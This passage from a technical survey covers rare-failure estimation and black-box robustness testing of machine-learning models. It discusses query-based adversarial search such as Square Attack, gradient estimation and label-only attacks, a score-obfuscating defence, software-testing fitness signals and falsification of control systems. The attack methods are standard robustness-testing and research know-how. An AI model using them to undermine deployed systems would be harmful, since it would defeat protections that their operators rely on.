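The rule assumes independent trials, and test designs can break this assumption without the tester noticing. Suppose a tester picks 100 photographs at random, submits 10,000 neighbours of each and sees no failures. If 3% of all photographs failed on every neighbour, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 5% of the time, so the upper limit on the failure probability across all photographs is about 3%. Applying the rule to the million queries would wrongly give a limit of $3\times10^{-6}$, ten thousand times lower. Testing one neighbour of each of a million randomly chosen photographs would justify that lower limit with the same number of queries.

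### Small probabilities at deployment scale

A failure with probability $10^{-8}$ can still matter if people use the system often enough. If a system with failure probability $p$ handles $D$ independent requests, the expected number of failures is $pD$. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI agents in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. With more than a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

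The chatbot ChatGPT is already used on that scale. In Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, an interview from November 2026, the company puts its output at 1.5 billion images a week. If one image in 100 million broke a safety rule, users would receive about

$$1.5\times10^9 \times 10^{-8} = 15$$

such images a week, or 780 a year. To expect no more than one a year, the developer would need a failure probability below about $1.3\times10^{-11}$. Showing this by random testing would take some 230 billion test images without a failure, which is three years of ChatGPT's output.

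The factor of three holds for any system. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number of failures in $D$ uses is at most one, a tester needs about $3D$ trials with no failures, drawn from the same distribution as the users' cases.

How serious 15 failures a week are depends on the harm they cause. A developer might accept 15 ugly images, but Yang and colleagues are concerned with events such as an agent deleting a production database.

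### Why testers still use random sampling

Random sampling is unbiased, which means that the average estimate over many repeated tests equals $p$, however few samples each test contains. A single test's estimate can still be far from $p$. With 10,000 samples and $p = 10^{-5}$, about 90% of tests give an estimate of zero, and most of the others give $10^{-4}$, which is ten times too high. Not every faster method is unbiased. Huang and colleagues show that the subset simulation estimate is biased for any finite number of samples, though the bias shrinks as the number grows.

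The formula for the number of samples needed contains $p$ and $\varepsilon$ but not the number of dimensions. A photograph with 150,000 numbers needs no more samples than one with 3,000 if their failure probabilities are equal. More dimensions increase the number of samples needed only by making failures rarer.

Random samples don't depend on each other's results, so a tester with 1,000 machines can finish almost 1,000 times sooner. A genetic algorithm is harder to run in parallel because it needs the results of one generation before it can build the next.

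Random sampling also needs only a pass or fail for each sample, not a measure of how close it came to failing, so it works even with an interface that returns only a label. A tester who stores the explanation maps can reuse the same samples for several definitions of failure. For example, moving SAFARI's cut-off from a correlation of 0.4 to 0.3 requires a recount but no new queries.

Researchers use random sampling to check faster methods wherever they can run enough samples. Yang and colleagues' estimator was on average over 800 times more efficient than random sampling on one group of events rarer than $10^{-7}$. Huang and colleagues checked subset simulation on an MNIST image against $10^8$ random samples. They describe a random sample of that size as accurate down to log probabilities of about −17 to −18.

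That description is generous, because at −17 the expected number of failures among $10^8$ samples is about four, which gives a relative error of 49%. At −18 the expected number is 1.5, and more than a fifth of such tests would find no failures. An error of this size looks small on a logarithmic plot, where a factor of two moves the estimate by only 0.7. The check can confirm the order of magnitude at −17, but it can reach a 10% error only for probabilities down to about $10^{-6}$, or −13.8. Most of the SAFARI averages lie well below that.

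Random sampling can also guard against errors in a faster, guided method. Uesato and colleagues suggest splitting the tests equally between the two. If random sampling finds at least several failures, the tester uses its estimate, and otherwise uses the guided one. At worst, this takes twice as many tests as random sampling alone.

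## What is lost when gradients are unavailable?

A gradient shows a tester which way to change an input to get closer to a failure, whereas a random sample shows only whether one neighbour fails. A tester who lacks gradients has to estimate that direction from queries, search without it, or take it from another model.

### What one backward pass gives

The gradient of the classification loss $J$ consists of $d$ slopes, one for each number in the image, giving the rate at which $J$ rises as that number increases. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all $d$ slopes in one pass back through the layers. This usually takes about as long as two or three ordinary runs of the network.

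To raise $J$ as fast as possible in an $L_\infty$ neighbourhood, the tester increases every number with a positive slope by $r$ and decreases the others by $r$. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph has $J=-0.45$ and all 3,072 slopes have a size of 0.01. At $r=0.03$, this move raises $J$ by about

$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 0.03 = 0.92,$$

which is twice what it takes to change the class. If the tester instead chooses at random whether each number goes up or down, most of the effects cancel, and $J$ typically moves by only $0.01 \times 0.03 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 0.017$. A random choice would have to land 27 standard deviations from the mean to change the class.

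### Rebuilding the gradient from queries

A black-box tester who sees scores can measure each slope by finite differences. This means moving one number up by a small amount $h$, then down by $h$, and comparing the results:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_k} \approx \frac{J(x'+h e_k)-J(x'-h e_k)}{2h},$$

where $e_k$ is a change of one unit to number $k$ alone. This takes $2d$ queries per gradient, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 301,056 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The gradient changes as the search moves, so 20 steps on CIFAR-10 would take 122,880 queries.

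A cheaper estimate changes all the numbers at once along $q$ random directions $u_i$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{J(x'+hu_i)-J(x'-hu_i)}{2h}\,u_i.$$

With $q$ random directions, each step now takes $2q$ queries whatever the image size, but the estimated gradient direction is much less accurate. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) show in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* that if the random directions are perpendicular to each other, the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient averages $q/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This is because each direction captures, on average, $1/d$ of the gradient's squared length. With 50 directions and 3,072 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.13, an angle of about 83 degrees.

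More precise measurements do not eliminate the error in a gradient estimated from the slope along one random direction. Even when that slope is exact, the variance of the estimate in $d$ dimensions is $d-1$ times the squared length of the gradient, according to *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025).

On a smooth function, the guaranteed gain from a step of well-chosen length is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient. The table applies this to a CIFAR-10 photograph.

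| Directions $q$ | Queries per step | Cosine | Gain relative to a true gradient step | Queries to match one gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.03% | 6,144 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.13 | 1.6% | 6,144 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 16% | 6,144 |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 1 | 100% | 6,144 |

Using fewer random directions reduces the number of queries per step but requires more steps. These effects cancel, so the factor of $d$ remains.

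Papers sometimes blur the distinction between the number of queries per step and the total. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacks DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes images of pages, and describes the number of queries as independent of image dimension. That is true of each step, but it is true of the total only because the paper fixes the number of steps at 20. The attack uses four directions per step and at most 181 queries per page. For a 640 by 640 pixel colour image, four directions would give a cosine of about 0.002 between the estimated and true gradients.

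None of the nine pages in the pilot met the criterion for success, a similarity of at most 0.05 between the new transcription and the original. The dimension may not be the only reason, because the system also rounds each image to 8 bits and compresses it as a JPEG, which can erase the small differences that the gradient estimate depends on.

The step $h$ must also be chosen carefully if the output is noisy, because the formula divides the noise by $2h$ along with the signal. A large $h$ reduces this error but blurs the result. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains that with random directions, the estimate describes a smoothed version of the function, averaged over nearby points. The paper's method reduces the variance by reusing queries from earlier steps, which works best if the gradient has changed little since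 then.

### Lower bounds on the number of queries

Theorists have asked whether a better algorithm could avoid the factor of $d$. A lower bound means that no algorithm can solve every problem in a given class with fewer queries. The table compares the bounds for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only function values, with the number of queries needed with gradients. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, and $\varepsilon$ is the required accuracy.

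| Problem | With gradients | With values only |
|---|---|---|
| Convex function, exact values | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Convex function, noisy values | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Smooth non-convex function, exact values | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Smooth non-convex function, noisy values | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | $d/\varepsilon^4$ |

The first row comes from *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It applies to functions with bounded slope on a ball of radius 1, where the algorithm must come within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum at least half the time. The rate holds when $\varepsilon$ is at least $1/\sqrt d$, and for smaller $\varepsilon$ the bound levels off near $d^2$. The second row comes from *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013)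 and covers algorithms that make two noisy evaluations per step.

For non-convex functions, Xia and Yuan (2026) consider an easier goal in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, which is to find a point where the gradient norm is at most $\varepsilon$. Their bounds require $d$ to be large compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and allow the algorithm to query anywhere, whereas a robustness tester has to stay in the neighbourhood. *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls* (2026) covers searches confined to a ball, with noisy values, and the factor of $d$ remains.

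These bounds are for the hardest function in a class. A real classifier may be much easier, and a tester who only wants a failure can stop as soon as $J$ reaches zero, long before finding a minimum.

### Searching with scores

Random search works without estimating a gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the tester makes a random change and queries the model with the result. If the change brings the top two class scores closer together, the tester keeps it and continues from there. Otherwise, the tester discards it and tries another. Each attempt takes one query, and a bad attempt doesn't undo earlier progress.

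Square Attack, a well-known example, changes square patches of the image. Javeri and colleagues compared it with other methods on 1,000 test images per dataset, with at most 1,000 queries per image. One of those methods, Bandit, estimates gradients and uses the similarity between neighbouring pixels and between successive steps. The averages below include only successful searches.

| Method | Dataset and model | Largest change | Success rate | Average queries |
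|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.05 per number | 99.4% | 112 |
| Square Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.0 in straight-line distance | 87.8% | 466 |
| Bandit | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.05 per number | 98.0% | 186 |
| Square Attack | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 per number | 99.5% | 134 |
| Bandit | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 per number | 87.1% | 252 |
| Bandit | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.05 per number | 76.5% | 320 |

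These counts are far below $2d$, and an ImageNet photograph with about 49 times as many numbers takes Square Attack only slightly longer than a CIFAR-10 one. A rough calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the boundary is flat, lies at straight-line distance $\delta$ and depends on many pixels. The tester estimates the gradient from $q$ random directions and then moves every number by $r$ according to the sign of its estimated slope. This crosses the boundary when

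$$q \gtrsim \frac{\pi}{2}\left(\frac{\delta}{r}\right)^2.$$

The accuracy of the estimate falls as $1/\sqrt d$, but the corner of the cube is $r\sqrt d$ from the centre, so the dimension cancels. With $\delta=0.2$ and $r=0.05$, about 25 directions, or 50 queries, are enough. A larger image can therefore require few extra queries, but only because its neighbourhood extends further in straight-line distance.

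If the limit is on straight-line distance, the number of directions needed depends on the dimension again. With a limit of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the same reasoning gives $q \gtrsim d\,\delta^2$, or about 123 directions. Square Attack's averages also rise about fourfold between the two limits, but the comparison is only suggestive because Square Attack does not estimate gradients.

Query counts from different papers are hard to compare. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) fits a statistical model to past queries, uses it to infer the gradient, and makes a few extra queries where they would most reduce the uncertainty. At a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, this method needed 216 queries on average to find a first misclassification, compared with 1,971 for random search. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a radius of 0.2, it needed 341, compared with 3,222. These are large gains over the chosen baselines, but the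 baselines did not include Square Attack, which averaged 112 queries in Javeri and colleagues' test on the same type of network at a quarter of the 0.2 radius.

### When the scores mislead

All of these searches rely on the returned scores. Javeri and colleagues built the Gradient Confusion Defense, which alters the scores but keeps the top label the same. It sets the new scores so that the gradients an attacker infers from them diverge from the true ones.

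An attacker testing a small random change will wrongly accept or reject it with a probability of about the angle between the true and inferred gradients divided by 180 degrees. On ten ImageNet photographs, many of the angles were near 50 degrees, which implies a wrong decision about 28% of the time. The defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.05, and from 97.9% to 33.8% on ViT-B/16, an image transformer tested on ImageNet.

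The researchers also tried two attacks adapted to defences of this type. On ViT-B/16, these succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images. Both did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, so the results are weak evidence of what a better-adapted attack could achieve.

The defence makes failures harder to find but doesn't remove any. Every neighbour has the same label as before, so the share of misclassified neighbours is unchanged. A search that uses only labels would get the same answers with or without the defence. A developer who wants to measure robustness should therefore test with the original scores.

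### Searching with labels only

A tester who sees only labels can score an input only as 0 if it keeps its original class and 1 if it does not. Small changes to the input can change this score only near the class boundary. Farther inside the original class, every small change scores 0, so all finite differences are zero and random search cannot tell which changes bring the input closer to a failure.

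Label-only methods therefore often start from a misclassified image, even one far outside the neighbourhood, and then look for a closer failure. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that searches over directions. Let $g(\theta)$ be the distance from the original image to the first misclassified point in direction $\theta$. This distance usually changes smoothly with $\theta$, so the tester again has a graded quantity to minimise.

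Measuring the distance to a failure along one direction takes a binary search, which halves the remaining interval with each query. Narrowing an interval of length 1 to about 0.001 takes ten queries, so comparing 50 new directions with the current one would take about 500 queries.

A cheaper test asks only whether the boundary is nearer or farther in the new direction. The tester rotates $\theta$ slightly, keeps the distance the same and makes one query. If the label is still the original one, the boundary is farther away in that direction, and if the label has changed, the boundary is nearer. Ma and colleagues calculate the accuracy of a gradient estimate built from $q$ of these answers. For large $d$, its expected cosine is close to

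$$\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{q}{d}}.$$

With 50 directions on CIFAR-10, this is 0.10, compared with 0.13 for exact slopes. Once the tester has reached the boundary, knowing only the sign reduces accuracy surprisingly little. The main extra work is reaching the boundary and finding it again after each step.

A tester looking for a change in the explanation while the predicted class stays the same is better off. The discrepancy $\mathfrak{D}$ is computed from the finished attribution maps, so it remains graded even if the classifier returns only a label.

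### Why explanations are harder to search

A Gradient×Input map contains the network's first derivatives, so the gradient of $\mathfrak{D}$ depends on its second derivatives. A tester who sees only class scores would have to estimate these from queries. Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* that simple finite differences need on the order of $d^2$ queries for this. That is about 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image. Some randomised estimates need only three or four queries, but their variance is high.

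In SAFARI the tester receives the map itself, so a finite-difference gradient of $\mathfrak{D}$ takes $2d$ queries. Even a white-box tester may gain less from gradients here than when searching for misclassifications, because the slopes of a ReLU network jump at the edges of its flat facets, and the derivative at a point inside a facet doesn't show that a jump is near.

LIME and the similar tool SHAP divide the image into patches that can change abruptly after a small change to the pixels, so there is no useful derivative through that step. If the tools use too few samples, their maps can also vary between runs on the same image, which adds noise to every finite difference.

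They are also slow. In addition to the MNIST timings above, Huang and colleagues report these timings for CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The last column extends their CelebA timings to 500,000 maps, enough for a genetic search with 500 generations of 1,000 neighbours.

| Explanation tool | 1,000 maps, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 maps, CelebA | 500,000 maps, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.09 s | 0.06 s | 31 seconds |
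| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 s | 0.28 s | 2.3 minutes |
| SHAP | 256 s | 693 s | 4.0 days |
| LIME | 294 s | 740 s | 4.3 days |

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over several versions of the image. Each CelebA image has 12,288 values, so a single coordinate-wise gradient of $\mathfrak{D}$ would require 24,576 LIME maps, which would take about five hours to compute.

Counting explanation queries can also understate the number of classifier runs. If LIME uses 500 samples per map, 500,000 maps require 250 million runs. A tester who runs LIME separately and is charged per prediction would pay for all of them.

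### Borrowing gradients from another model

A tester may have full access to another model trained for the same task. The simplest way to use this substitute is to find an image that makes it fail, using its gradients, and submit the same image to the target. Each attempt takes one query, but Ma and colleagues describe the success rate of such transfers as inconsistent.

A safer approach treats the substitute's gradient as one more direction to test. If its cosine with the true gradient is $a$, and the tester adds $q$ random directions, Cheng and colleagues show that the expected squared cosine of the combined estimate is

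$$a^2 + \frac{q}{d-1}(1-a^2).$$

On CIFAR-10 with $q=50$ and $a=0.3$, this is 0.105, so the cosine rises from 0.13 to about 0.32. Reaching that accuracy with random directions alone would take about 320 of them. If the substitute's gradient is useless ($a=0$), the tester loses only the queries spent on testing it. The same method also works without a substitute, using the previous step's gradient estimate as the extra direction.

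This safety depends on measuring how far the slope rises or falls along the borrowed direction. If the tester learns only the sign, a good substitute gets the same weight as a random direction. In the example above, with 50 directions, Ma and colleagues' formula gives a cosine of only 0.14. Their stronger method, Prior-OPT, uses a few more queries to weight each substitute by its quality.

Substitutes are least reliable when the tester wants one particular wrong class, because a direction that leads to that class in the target may lead to a different class in the substitute. Substitutes for specialised systems can also be hard to train. Sun and colleagues point out that training one for DeepSeek-OCR would take a large labelled collection of documents.

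For gradient-based explanations, the substitute has to match the target's gradients as well as its labels, because the explanation maps depend on those gradients. Two networks can assign the same classes and still have quite different gradients, so a substitute that is good at predicting misclassifications may be poor at predicting when the target's explanation will change.

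## What makes an auxiliary signal useful?

A search without gradients is guided only by the feedback from its queries, and what that feedback measures can matter more than how the search works. Suppose, for example, that a lock has 20 on/off switches and only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings opens it.

If the lock gives no other feedback, the tester has to go through the settings one by one, which takes about 524,000 tries on average. If a display shows the number of correct switches, the tester can start from any setting, flip one switch at a time, keep every flip that raises the number, and open the lock within 21 tries.

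| Feedback | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| Open or shut | about 524,000 on average |
| Also whether the first ten switches are all correct | about 1,000 on average |
| Also the number correct, but only from 18 upwards | about 5,000 on average |
| Also the number correct, always | at most 21 |
| Also the number wrong, which the search tries to raise | almost never opens |

In the last row, the greedy search moves to the setting with every switch wrong and stays there. It opens the lock only if it starts at the correct setting or if the first switch it flips is the only wrong one, which is true of 2 in 1,048,576 starting points. Trying 21 settings at random would be about ten times as likely to succeed.

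Graded feedback therefore helps only if it rises towards failure. López and Azarbahram (2026), who simulate breakdowns in wireless networks in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, require it to rise only on average, so it may fall for a while before a failure. They also want it to give early warning. The display in the third row does not, because it stays blank until at least 18 switches are correct, which happens in only about one in 5,000 random settings.

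A signal must also take less time to read than the queries it saves would take. The full count would still be worth using if each reading took 20,000 times as long as a plain try, but not 30,000 times.

The signal should also be hard to improve without causing a failure. Driving tests can use the miss distance, the smallest gap between two vehicles, but a search that minimises it may produce many close but harmless passes of parked cars. Corso and colleagues say in their survey that a cost function should cross its threshold exactly when the system breaks the safety property. This prevents false alarms, although a search can still get stuck just short of the threshold.

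### The flag problem in software testing

Search-based software testing treats the choice of test inputs as an optimisation problem. Suppose some faulty code runs only if `x == 42`. If the tester learns only whether the condition held, 43 looks no better than two billion. Programs often store such yes-or-no results in a variable called a flag, so researchers call this the flag problem.

The usual remedy is the branch distance, which measures how far a condition is from being true. For whole numbers,

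$$d(a = b) = |a-b|, \qquad d(a < b) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a<b,\\ a-b+1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2025) uses the condition above as an example, with distance $|x-42|$. At $x = 100$ the distance is 58. A simple search can double its step while the distance falls and go back to steps of 1 when it stops falling. Starting from 100, this search reaches 42 in 15 runs. Random guessing among 32-bit integers would take about 4.3 billion runs.

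A condition may also lie inside others, so that many runs never reach it. Han, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, use the standard solution of adding two terms:

$$F = \text{approach level} + \left(1 - 1.001^{-d}\right).$$

The approach level counts the enclosing conditions that the run has yet to get past, and $d$ is the branch distance at the condition where it took the wrong branch. Suppose the program checks `x == 42` only if $a > 0$ and $b > 0$. A run with $a=1$ and $b=-5$ fails the second check by a distance of 6 and scores 1.006. A run that passes both checks with $x=100$ scores 0.056, which is better because the search minimises $F$. The second term stays below 1, so a run that gets past more of the enclosing conditions always scores better, whatever the branch distances.

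This formula helps little very far from the goal. Beyond a distance of about 37,000, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the second term to exactly 1, so the landscape is flat again.

Text comparisons cause the same problem. *Advanced White-Box Heuristics for Search-Based Fuzzing of REST APIs* (2023) gives the example of checking whether a string equals "Hello", which by default returns only true or false. It also describes ways to rewrite such checks. If the check instead returned the number of matching letters, a tester could fix one letter at a time and finish within 256 tries, even though there are 380 million five-letter strings of upper- and lower-case letters.

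Flat landscapes are common in real programs. Sahin and colleagues took random walks of 1,000 steps through the possible tests of 23 web services and recorded the distances for 7,029 branches, the possible outcomes of conditions in the code. Averaged across services, the longest stretch in which the distance did not change took up 82% of the walk. Most flat stretches came from flags and checks for missing values.

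Guided search still covered 47.4% of the code lines on average, compared with 31.2% for the random walk. Sahin and colleagues do not treat this as a strict comparison, because one test can contain several calls to a service. But the random walk made more calls on average, so its lower coverage was not due to making fewer calls.

Guided search probably benefits from more than the slope. In one service, it satisfied comparisons between two integers in 94% of runs, against 7% for the random walk. It did almost as well on comparisons with zero, which are mostly flags, satisfying them in 89% of runs, against 7% for the random walk. Guided search also keeps tests that have reached a condition and modifies them, which can help even where there is no slope.

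A black-box tester cannot compute a branch distance, because that requires access to the program's code. But a classifier that returns only a label presents the same problem as a flag, and the margin $J$ solves it in the same way that branch distance does.

### A margin for control systems

The requirements for a car or an aircraft often concern a whole period of time, for example that the speed must never exceed a limit. Engineers write them in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Each requirement then has a numerical margin $\rho$, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it does not. The margin follows from a few rules:

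$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(h \ge 0) &= h, & \rho(\text{not } A) &= -\rho(A),\\
\rho(A \text{ and } B) &= \min(\rho(A),\rho(B)), & \rho(A \text{ or } B) &= \max(\rho(A),\rho(B)),\\
\rho(\text{always } A) &= \min_t \rho(A,t), & \rho(\text{eventually } A) &= \max_t \rho(A,t).
\end{aligned}$$

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through a requirement that a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. At each moment the margin is 120 minus the speed, and "always" takes the smallest value, so

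$$\rho = 120 - \text{peak speed in the first 20 seconds}.$$

In one run, the throttle was fully open at the first three of seven control points and closed afterwards. The speed peaked at 119.6 within the time limit, leaving a margin of 0.42. With the throttle fully open throughout, the speed peaked at 120.2 and the margin was −0.21, which is a failure. A pass-or-fail test would have given the first run the same result as a run in which the car never moved.

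Margins are harder to use when a requirement combines quantities of different sizes. Take the aircraft rule that horizontal separation $d_h$ and vertical separation $d_v$ must never be below 500 and 100 feet at the same moment. Its margin is

$$\rho = \min_t \max(d_h - 500,\; d_v - 100).$$

A separation of 700 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically exceeds the limits of 500 and 100 feet by 200 and 150 feet. The margin is the larger excess, so the search can lower it only by reducing the horizontal gap. Dividing each excess by its limit gives 0.4 and 1.5, so the search must reduce the vertical gap instead. Corso and colleagues note that normalising requires knowing the range of each variable, which testers may not know in advance. They also describe a method that keeps a separate margin for each variable and learns which one to reduce next.

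Taking the minimum and maximum also discards information, because the margin often depends on a single moment of a run. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a language model the margins from earlier simulations and asked it to propose the next input. On most benchmarks, the model did better when they also supplied variable names, output values and the moment that determined the margin.

### Where signals come from

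Signals differ in the access they need and in what must be true for them to help.

| Signal | Access needed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Output margin, such as $J$ | Scores for the possible answers | A smaller lead for the current answer means that a failure is closer |
| Distance to violating a rule | A precise rule and the variables it mentions | Those variables change gradually on the way to a violation |
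| Explanation discrepancy, such as $\mathfrak{D}$ | Finished attribution maps | Small changes in a map lead to larger ones |
| Novelty or coverage | A way to describe and compare behaviour | Failures lie in behaviour that earlier tests did not reach |
| Predicted failure probability | Past cases with known outcomes | New failures resemble old ones |
| Partial-output score | Unfinished outputs, and usually a way to continue from them | Early signs of failure tend to last |

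SAFARI builds its fitness functions from $J$ and $\mathfrak{D}$. If a tester sees only passes and failures, a learned predictor can supply graded scores, provided there are enough failures to learn from. Weighted-ensemble sampling, a method for rare failures of language models, uses scores on unfinished text to decide which continuations to sample more.

Novelty is the only signal in the table that does not point towards failure. On the lock, a search for new settings would avoid repeats but still take 524,000 tries on average. Novelty works better when many inputs lead to the same behaviour, because the search then stops using queries on behaviour it has already found.

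The rules of temporal logic can sometimes give an upper bound on a run's final margin before the run ends. If the car has reached a speed of 110 after ten seconds, the margin at the end cannot be more than 10. The tester can then spend the remaining simulation time on the runs with the lowest bounds.

Testers can also combine signals. Corso and colleagues suggest searching for likely failures by minimising $c(\mathbf{x}) - \lambda p(\mathbf{x})$, where $c$ measures safety, $p$ is the probability of the disturbances and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that probability. If $\lambda$ is too large, the search will favour ordinary runs without failures.

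### The ideal signal

For a system that develops step by step, the ideal signal is the probability $v(s)$ that a run now in state $s$ will eventually fail. Researchers who simulate molecules call this the committor. It equals 1 in a failure state and 0 in a state where the run has ended safely. Elsewhere it is an average over the possible next steps:

$$v(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, v(s'),$$

where $x$ is a disturbance and $s'$ is the state it leads to.

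Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, use this probability to choose disturbances in driving simulations. Instead of the natural probability $p(x \mid s)$, they sample with probability

$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, v(s')}{v(s)}.$$

Suppose another car speeds up with probability 0.01. The probability of a crash is 0.5 if it speeds up and 0.0001 if it doesn't. The overall crash probability is then $v(s) = 0.005 + 0.000099 = 0.005099$, and the new rule makes the car speed up with probability $0.005/0.005099$, or about 98%.

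Along a whole run, the factors of $v$ cancel except for the first and last, leaving the run's natural probability divided by the overall failure probability. With an exact $v$, every run would therefore end in failure, and each failure would occur in its natural proportion.

Computing $v$ is difficult. Each vehicle in the simulation has 900 possible states, so two vehicles have 810,000 joint states and five have about $6 \times 10^{14}$. The researchers solved the problem for pairs of vehicles and trained a network to combine the answers. Although the resulting $v$ was only approximate, it raised the share of runs that ended in a crash from 0.11% to 22% in the five-vehicle test, about a 200-fold increase.

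Exact values are rarely available, because $v$ at the starting state is the failure probability the tester wants to find. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) describes the committor as the best choice in theory but unknown in most cases, and researchers were still working on approximations in *Approximating committor functions* (2026).

A search that only compares candidates, such as a greedy search or a tournament, needs only the order of their failure probabilities. If three states have failure probabilities of $10^{-9}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$, scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choices. The sampling rule above, however, needs the actual ratios.

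Order is also what matters in adaptive multilevel splitting, which repeatedly replaces the lowest-scoring of $N$ runs with a copy of another run, restarted partway through. Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, derive a formula for its error. For a failure probability $p$ and large $N$, it gives a squared relative error of

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\ln\frac{1}{p} + V\right),$$

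where $V$ measures how much the failure probability varies among states with the same score. If the score orders states exactly as $v$ does, $V$ is zero. Physical distance often falls short of this, since two cars can be equally far from a collision while only one is braking. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) accordingly calls thresholds based on distance alone far from optimal and recommends grouping states by their chance of reaching the target.

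For a finished image, the ideal signal $v$ is 1 if the image fails and 0 if it does not, so it adds no information beyond a failure flag. It can take values in between only if some random changes are still to come. A margin such as $J$ helps because it suggests which images are likely to fail after a few more changes.

### Deceptive signals and the no-free-lunch theorem

A signal can give the search a clear direction and still lead it away from the fault. Suppose a program sets $r = 1/d$, or $r = 0$ if $d = 0$, and a fault appears only when $r = 0$. The branch distance, $|r|$, is 1 at $d = 1$ and 0.01 at $d = 100$, so a search that minimizes it moves ever further from $d = 0$, the only value that triggers the fault.

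Signals based on distance can also miss the start of a failure. In one crash from the five-vehicle test, a car turned on its indicator but drove straight on, and the tested vehicle pulled out in front of it. When the indicator came on, the failure probability $v$ would have risen at once, but the miss distance would not have changed, because the indicator did not bring the vehicles any closer.

David Wolpert and William Macready published a more general limit in 1997, the no-free-lunch theorem. All search methods that never repeat a query perform equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible function on a finite set of inputs. On the lock, this is like averaging over every way of assigning numbers to settings. For each assignment that leads a greedy search to the key, others lead it away, and in most assignments the numbers follow no pattern.

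The usual reply is that real systems are not drawn at random from all possible functions. A table assigning an arbitrary label to every possible CIFAR-10-sized image would need about $10^{7398}$ entries. A ResNet-18 has only about 11 million weights, so it can represent only a minute fraction of such tables. The network therefore has structure, but only tests can show whether a particular signal follows that structure.

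For image classifiers, Square Attack's averages of little more than 100 queries are good evidence that class scores often help a search find failures. For control systems, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare their method, LLM-Falsifier, with random sampling and with results from an annual competition between testing tools, which Khandait et al. (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP 2025*. Each method had ten runs, and the table gives the average number of simulations in the runs that found a failure.

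| Requirement | Best competition tool | Random sampling | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed at most 120 | 4.8 | no failures found | 1.0 |
| Car speed under an engine-speed condition | 6.2 | 251.3 | 4.7 |
| Steam condenser | 45.1 | no failures found | no failures found |
| Chasing cars, fifth requirement | 31.4 | 28.5 | 17.1 |
| Neural-network controller | 2.0 | 38.6 | 97.0 (one run only) |

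On each of the 21 requirements, the best competition tool found a failure in every run. Random sampling did so on only 12, and it needed more simulations on 11 of those. Choosing the best tool for each requirement after seeing the results could exaggerate the advantage, but FReaK was the best tool on 20 of the 21. FReaK also learns a simplified model of the system, so its advantage does not come from the robustness margin alone.

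LLM-Falsifier had not yet received a margin when it ran its first simulation, so a margin cannot explain its successes there. For the speed limit, it was enough to know that an open throttle makes a car go faster. Such knowledge can replace an auxiliary signal when the variables have familiar meanings.

It did not help with the neural-network controller, where LLM-Falsifier found a failure in only one of ten runs. LLM-Falsifier was limited to 100 simulations, while the other methods were allowed 1,500. Random sampling needed an average of 38.6 simulations per failure, so it would succeed in about nine runs out of ten with the same limit of 100. The lower limit therefore does not explain LLM-Falsifier's result. FReaK needed only two simulations on average, so the controller had structure that a search could use, but LLM-Falsifier did not find it.

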